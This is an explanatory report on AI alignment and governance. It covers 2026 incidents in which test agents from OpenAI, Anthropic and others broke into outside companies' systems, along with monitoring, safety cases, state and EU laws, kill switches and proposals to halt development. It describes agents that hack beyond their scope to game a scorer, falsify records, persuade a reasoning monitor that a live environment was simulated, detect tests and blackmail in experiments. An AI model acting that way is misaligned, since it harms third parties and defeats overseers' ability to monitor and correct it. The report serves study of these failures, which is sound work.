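Anthropic researchers also taught the constitution more directly. They trained a model on AI-written documents about Claude's values and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, much as models learn from ordinary text. Many of the stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and none were specifically about blackmail. With a large enough set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

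This is good evidence that teaching principles can change behavior in situations the training never mentioned, but weaker evidence about future AI. The experiments used older, mostly small models, and a 1% rate of blackmail would still be alarming in a system that millions of people use. Kutasov and colleagues call their methods only part of the solution and say they can't rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in some situation their tests don't cover.

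### How far the training reaches

Others at Anthropic are less optimistic about this kind of training. Lindsey (2026), who studies what happens inside the company's models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that direct training on temptations had narrow effects and training on ethical advice had broad ones. But they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, so they can't reliably predict which lessons will carry over to a new situation.

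OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports worse results from a similar approach. Training a model on documents about AIs behaving badly made it less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. OpenAI used a different model and different documents, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's result. But it suggests that the details matter a great deal, and that another developer couldn't copy the method and expect it to work.

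New problems have also appeared since the blackmail test. In July 2026, Anthropic described simulations in which leading models from several developers altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. A company that fixes each failure it finds may keep improving its scores on old tests while its models misbehave in other ways.

A good score can also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognizing tests. A model that sees thousands of artificial temptations could learn to resist temptation, to recognize artificial situations, or both. In Anthropic's original blackmail study, a model misbehaved more when it said it thought the situation was real.

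The new Model Spec has a rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if its task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, and would extend it to all effects.

### Whether the measures add up

All of these plans share two weaknesses. The same company writes the rules, trains the model to follow them and judges its own success. And listing sensible measures doesn't show that together they make a system safe.

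Anthropic's experiment illustrates the first problem. The company wrote the constitution, its model produced and rewrote the training data, and its own tests measured the result. The model would have learned any mistake in the constitution even if every step had gone perfectly. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, but outsiders would find it hard to tell how large the gap is from the company's statements alone.

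DeepMind's answer to the second problem is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe. It forces the developer to say which assumptions the argument depends on, so that a red team can attack them. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that an AI won't cause severe harm through misalignment:

- **Inability.** The AI couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried.
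- **Supervision.** If it tried, people would notice and stop it in time.
- **Incentives.** Its training gave it the intended goals.
- **Understanding.** People understand the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs.

In 2025, they thought the argument from inability was right for the models of the time but might soon stop applying. It is already harder to make for some systems, since OpenAI's *Research and releases* now lists a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra discussing its "critical cybersecurity capabilities". The argument from incentives requires evidence that training covered the situations the AI will meet, but the results on generalization are very mixed.

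Understanding AI models is still a long way off, as Shah and colleagues said in 2025, and DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the team says it now works on more immediate safety problems. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic. These teams may well do more good this way, but the argument from understanding depends on the kind of research they have cut back.

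That leaves developers relying heavily on supervision, which is also getting harder. People have monitored models partly by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. *Returning to ARC* warns that different safety methods may all fail at about the same point, before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

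A safety case would also have to estimate how much risk remains. DeepMind can't yet do this, although it has the most explicit method for combining its layers. It can measure how hard it is for a red team to get at a dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues say that relating this to the overall risk needs more research.

AI companies have been criticized for checking their own work, and their main response is to let outsiders check it. In 2023, Anthropic said it planned to let an independent organization evaluate the abilities and safety of its models. OpenAI uses outside red teams and has worked with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. In 2026, it published a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment in its models, along with six initial reports. DeepMind's plan allows for outside partners to test its safeguards.

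Outside evaluators can find failures that a company missed or would prefer not to disclose. But they depend on the company for access, and much of this cooperation is voluntary, although some laws now require developers to publish their safety plans. Measuring how well a model follows its constitution also doesn't establish whether the constitution is right or how much risk is acceptable. Shah and colleagues write that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe, but their plan doesn't cover the governance this would require.

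## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies confirmed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, though nobody had asked the models to attack those organizations. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reports a case at Meta, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reports on Google. The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic are much better documented. Both companies say they rely on defense in depth, so their cases show how layered protections work in practice.

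### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to obtain a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no internet access.

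Two accounts of the incident appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work. Together, the accounts give this timeline:

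| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent left a note for other agents on a shared server. | – |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet through the same server. | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. |
| July 4–7 | Heavy use by agents crashed the server. | Security staff replaced the server, which erased the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. |
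| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board. | – |
| July 11 | Agents got into Hugging Face's servers. | – |
| July 13 | Agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. | Hugging Face locked the agents out. |
| July 16 | – | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. |
| July 19 | Agents gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
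| July 21 | – | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. |

METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many agents had tasks they couldn't do. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. However, the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag.

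According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR treats this as a misalignment incident. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the intended weakness, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Under the definitions in Google DeepMind's safety plan, this is misalignment rather than a mistake, because the agent knew that its developer wouldn't want the attack.

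Whether one agent held back also depended on what other agents did. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

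Some agents refused, and others objected only to particular tactics. One agent found login credentials for Hugging Face and shared them with the others, but vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some had no obvious way to report what they saw, and others treated the message board as the authority to consult.

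OpenAI thinks its training contributed. It trains some agents to work together through an approved tool, and it believes the habit of working together spread to agents that didn't have the tool. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this behavior. Training was the layer meant to give the agents good aims, but it made some of the trouble more likely.

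### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. On July 30, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations. The incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, according to TechSpot. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It disclosed this incident in September, along with an assessment of the models' alignment. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

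All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Each test gave Claude a fictional target and a flag to retrieve. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | What it concluded about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
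| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and later got into a security company's database. | It repeatedly said that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. | It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. |
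| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated organizations' accounts. | It decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet, then realized its mistake and stopped. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | In January 2026, it broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. | Anthropic has not yet examined this case in depth. |

Anthropic judged the incidents more harshly as it learned more. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they kept working on the task even when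 this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness.

The best evidence for this comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers restarted the model partway through and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior didn't meaningfully change unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. The model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore seems to have depended partly on what it was trying to do.

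Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model had stopped by itself in the real incident but continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by luck.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models hid their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise. It thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

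Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on August 4. During AISI's testing, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the incident didn't require a misconfiguration.

### What disabled several layers at once

The two companies' protections can be compared layer by layer:

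| Layer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Failed in most of the agents that found the message board, although some refused to take part. | Failed for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. The research model eventually stopped. |
| **Instructions** | Failed. They stated the permitted method, and agents knowingly ignored it. | Failed. They were wrong about the internet and set no limits on targets. |
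| **Isolation** | Failed. Agents reached both the internet and one another. | Absent by mistake. |
| **Monitoring** | Mostly absent. A general security alert worked on July 19. | The usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. |
| **Human review** | Failed to act on the early signs, then responded once the alert came. | Found the incidents only in later searches. |

At Anthropic, one misconfiguration weakened several of these layers. It gave the models internet access that the people running the tests thought they didn't have, which removed the isolation and made the instructions false. Those instructions gave Claude a reason to think that nothing it attacked was real, which weakened whatever its training had taught it about avoiding harm.

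The same belief can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior, and the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A third kind of monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward and reads the model's reasoning, caught two incidents but missed the worst one, which involved Mythos 5. The model's reasoning had persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated, and it would have done so whether or not Mythos 5 sincerely believed this.

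Belief in a simulation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's agents knew that their targets were real. Another cause, shared by both companies, was that they treated these runs as tests. They left out safeguards that protect their public products and relied on isolation instead, so little else could stop the agents when isolation failed. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

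The missing layers probably mattered a lot at OpenAI too. In a test OpenAI built afterward, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI had also developed monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't using them on the tests that led to the break-ins. OpenAI says the monitors' current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

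Developers have a good reason to remove some safeguards in a test of this kind. If a model refuses every request to hack something, its developer learns nothing about how dangerous it would be without the refusals. But a monitor that only alerted people when an agent left its sandbox would not have spoiled the test.

OpenAI intended two separate restrictions, one keeping the agents off the internet and the other keeping them apart from one another. Both depended on a single shared server, which the agents could access to install software, much as Fukushima's generators were all within reach of the same wave. Through that server, the agents reached the internet and found one another.

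An average failure rate can mislead when a model rarely meets a dangerous situation but usually fails in it. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But when researchers recreated a misconfigured test whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The arithmetic of shared causes follows the same pattern, with a rare condition accounting for most of the risk that remains after adding layers.

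The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of the recreated tests. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because, in its recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, these models took harmful actions only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated.

### Whether the warnings came in time

Supporters of combined strategies can point to what went well. Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they got in. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in within a day of its alert and disclosed this the next day. The company says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and both companies agreed to outside investigations. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the security executive Ross McKerchar regards the incidents mainly as failures of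 containment and argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome.

Layers can give people time to respond, but in this case nobody used most of that time. Agents first reached the internet on May 26, and the alert that led OpenAI to the attack came 54 days later, on July 19. By then, Hugging Face had kept the agents out for six days. An OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, but the people in charge of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They treated the incident as an ordinary security problem and fixed the server. Within about a day of the restart, agents were communicating again.

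Luck may also have limited the damage. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. At Anthropic, nobody noticed the January incident until August.

On this evidence, disclosure worked much better than detection. The harm was limited, but it included access to private data and the deletion of a real company's records. One of the METR report's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

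The agents also learned to falsify the records that people would use to investigate them, which is a less obvious reason for concern. METR found faked actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones it identified were small experiments, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the same techniques could also mislead a monitor or an investigator who relies on those records.

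The incidents are weaker evidence that a complete set of layers would fail together, because neither company had one. The claims that the missing safeguards would have worked also come from the companies that left them out. OpenAI tested its monitors on the incident after using lessons from it to improve them, so they would probably do less well on something new.

METR's investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, although METR says its report notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigators agreed not to assess how well the safeguards had worked or whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the copies misled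 the investigators.

A handful of cases that companies found in their own records can't show how often such incidents happen. Companies that search harder will find more, and a search may miss some, as Anthropic's first search did. A list of break-ins may also leave out attacks that a safeguard stopped early, so it can't show how often safeguards work.

The cases also can't show which company's models are safer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that its first three incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The article also raises the possibility that such disclosures are partly marketing, since admitting that a model hacked someone advertises how capable it is.

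There is some evidence that the underlying behavior isn't confined to these tests. The Decoder reports that a METR study from May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes, and some tried to cover up what they had done.

### Monitoring after the incidents

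OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also locked away the research model behind most of the attack. New training is meant to reward agents for recognizing that a task is broken and stopping safely. It is also meant to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

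The company's monitors now send automatic alerts to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the failure in May, when the people who saw the warning signs were not the people who could have stopped the agents. OpenAI eventually wants the most severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown.

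By late August, OpenAI also required monitoring of written reasoning in every reinforcement learning run and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the stages of an internal monitoring system. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer examines what the agent is doing, further AI agents investigate, and people respond. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes this monitoring as part of a defense in depth that starts with sandboxes during research.

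Anthropic has strengthened its test environments and monitoring, and it now sets requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. Its pre-release testing had not revealed how serious the problem was, partly because it had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution. The company has added one but expects other gaps remain. It has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks.

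Much of this depends on being able to tell what a model is doing, which is becoming harder. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

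OpenAI's several stages of AI review may also share a weakness, because reasoning that persuades one AI reviewer that nothing real is at stake may persuade the next one too. Probes of a model's internal activity don't rely on what the model writes, so they are more likely to fail under different conditions than the AI reviewers do. But probes may not give a clear answer. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements about the simulation differed from its internal state.

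## Laws, and the proposal to halt development

Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic did after the summer's break-ins was voluntary. They chose what to publish and which outsiders to invite in, and either company could drop its new monitors if a competitor pulled ahead. A law can make such measures mandatory. Laws are also the usual remedy for what Korinek calls the social control problem, where an AI does what its operator wants but harms everyone else.

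### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

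A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, what precautions it takes, how it protects its models' weights and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

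Each company writes its own framework, and the state can penalize the company for breaking it. This makes the company's promises enforceable, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind this design. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed. So the state lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design the precautions while it collects evidence for stricter rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that moves faster than detailed rules can. Few experts can do the verifying, and companies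 want to hire them too. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find problems that the company missed or played down, which publishing a framework would not reveal.

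The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models have to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They also have to reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

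| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| **Threshold for the main duties** | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue | 10²⁵ operations |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
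| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million (0.005% of revenue) in California and $600 million (3%) in the EU. The American laws therefore depend more on embarrassing developers and informing officials than on fines.

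### The break-in that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face came six months after SB 53 took effect. California said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone is injured or killed. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is the closest to what OpenAI's agents did. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents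 faked some of their actions to try to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is a control.

A broader definition might have made a difference. Some OpenAI staff noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet. If that had counted as a reportable incident, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. Shortening the deadline alone would have achieved nothing here. But the broader definition would have worked only if the staff had understood what they were seeing.

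All the reporting rules share a weakness, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. If the developer doesn't notice an incident, officials in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels all hear nothing. The three reporting laws are therefore closer to one layer of protection than to three. Auditors and whistleblowers are better additions because they may notice things the developer misses.

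SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who notices strange traffic on a server may have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

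There is little other evidence about whether SB 53 works. The state will publish anonymized summaries of incident reports once a year, starting in 2027. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's tougher 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

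### Making someone pay

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out his claims that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, that this makes it a "public nuisance" under state law, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the challenge is shared, that is a fair reason to prefer general rules to lawsuits, although it doesn't help the victims.

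Liability can give a company a financial reason to take costly precautions. Suppose a monitor costs a company $10 million a year and lowers the annual chance that its AI agents do $2 billion in damage to other people from 2% to 1%. The monitor prevents $20 million a year in expected damage, twice what it costs, but the company gets none of that benefit if it never has to pay for the damage. If it faces only a $1 million fine, the monitor saves it an expected $10,000 a year. If it has to pay for all the damage, the monitor saves it the full $20 million.

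Liability doesn't work as an incentive for the largest harms. If the company has only $500 million to lose, the monitor saves it just $5 million a year, and it is better off taking the risk. Nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone, so liability can't be the main protection against one.

A rule that applies to all competitors can also reduce the safety tax. If every company has to install a guardrail that slows its agents, customers can't switch to a faster rival unless they can buy from a country without the rule. Technical research can reduce the slowdown, but it can't force competitors to install the guardrail.

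### The kill switch

On September 18, 2026, Newsom returned to one idea from the bill he had vetoed. He ordered two state agencies to recommend new safety rules, including a requirement for a "kill switch" that would shut down certain AI systems in an emergency. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as a response to public alarm over the break-ins. The order itself didn't require a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

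The recommendations came out two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards rather than leave them to companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. It would also give the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

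According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use its shutdown power when a company refused to contain a system itself. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down and report critical incidents within 48 hours. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, because an auditor that depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

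All of this was still a proposal in early December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown authority, and legislators can introduce new bills starting December 7.

Jason Goldman, an expert adviser to California Governor Newsom, listed "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance, according to the governor's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). If a model runs only on its developer's servers, staff can cut the power. But they can't reach a stolen copy, and if the developer has published the weights, there may be thousands of copies in dozens of countries.

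The switch also has to be out of the AI's reach. By July 19, OpenAI's agents had full control of one of the company's research clusters. If the shutdown software had run on that cluster, the agents could have disabled it. This kind of risk is why Carey wanted a shutdown mechanism to depend on as little as possible. One safer design would make a model stop unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue, so breaking the mechanism would also stop the model. But an AI that learned to forge the signal could keep itself running.

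If a model doesn't resist during a drill, the drill can't show whether the switch would work on a model that does. Somebody also has to decide to use the switch. A switch would have been little use to OpenAI before its July 19 alert, because the people in charge didn't know they needed it.

A legislature can require a reliable off-switch, but engineers still have to invent it. Other legal requirements also depend on safety methods that the law can't create. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its precautions, but the developer can fully comply even if those precautions won't work on its next model. Outside auditors could usefully report that no adequate method exists, but they can't supply one. A ban on development avoids this problem because developers can obey it without a working safety method.

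### MIRI's argument for stopping

In September, according to Kuang, several AI industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether until somebody knows how to make it safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out the argument for halting development in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers make a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the AI's behavior scores well. They don't write its aims, and nobody can tell what those aims are by looking at the numbers.

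Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's aims to differ from what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. Similarly, an AI rewarded for being helpful might end up wanting something that resembles helpfulness only under training conditions. A superintelligence with almost any such aim would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and people could not stop it.

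They also argue that developers get only one real attempt, because methods tested on AIs too weak to take over must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to.

This is an argument against combined strategies as well as single techniques. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that superintelligence is a shared cause of failure that would defeat every layer at once. It could persuade human reviewers, deceive the monitors and find the flaw in the sandbox, so adding a fourth layer would gain a developer very little.

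The weakest point of the argument may be the sharp line between AIs that are safe to test and AIs that are not. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both expect progress gradual enough for people to learn from each generation's failures. The summer's break-ins are some evidence for that view, because they were serious but nobody died, and both companies changed their practices. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an AI capable of defeating humanity has no reason to warn people first. Which side is right depends on whether the lessons from weaker models still hold for much stronger ones.

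MIRI thinks researchers are nowhere near solving alignment and need much more time, but it doesn't think the problem is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might find a solution. A halt is therefore a temporary measure, much as capability control was for Bostrom. MIRI rejects today's combinations of methods but still expects that people will eventually need a technical solution.

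ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants a prohibition too. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), would ban superintelligence for 20 years. Because nobody can be sure in advance which system will be superintelligent, the plan would also ban abilities that might lead to superintelligence, including the ability to improve other AI and the ability to break out of its environment. The agents that left OpenAI's sandbox had the second ability. California's proposal to cap AI that designs its own successors is a milder form of the ban on AI that improves other AI.

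### How inspectors would check

A treaty needs to limit something that inspectors can count, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes computing power. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, would have to register it and let inspectors monitor its use.

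The two limits work together. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone who wanted to cheat by reaching that total in a month would need about 1,000 chips.

Countries have some chance of tracking chips in such numbers. Most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments could follow new chips from the factory, move existing ones into declared data centers and send inspectors. Intelligence agencies could look for undeclared sites, and whistleblowers could report them.

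The low threshold makes the treaty safer but harder to enforce. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month takes about 100,000 H100s, which might draw 140 megawatts, and a site that large is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time takes a hundredth of that power, and its hardware could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

Progress in software makes this harder still. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After about four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve roughly what takes 10²⁶ now. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into such methods. This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell what a few mathematicians are working on.

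### Objections to a halt

The most common objection is that some country will defect and get the technology before those that stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that getting superintelligence first is no advantage, because it would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. But a government that put the chance of disaster at 10% and the chance of lasting dominance at 90% might well cheat, and might expect its rival to do the same. Governments therefore have to agree on the danger before they can agree on a treaty, and they don't yet agree on the danger. Kuang reports that US President Donald Trump has called the recent appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

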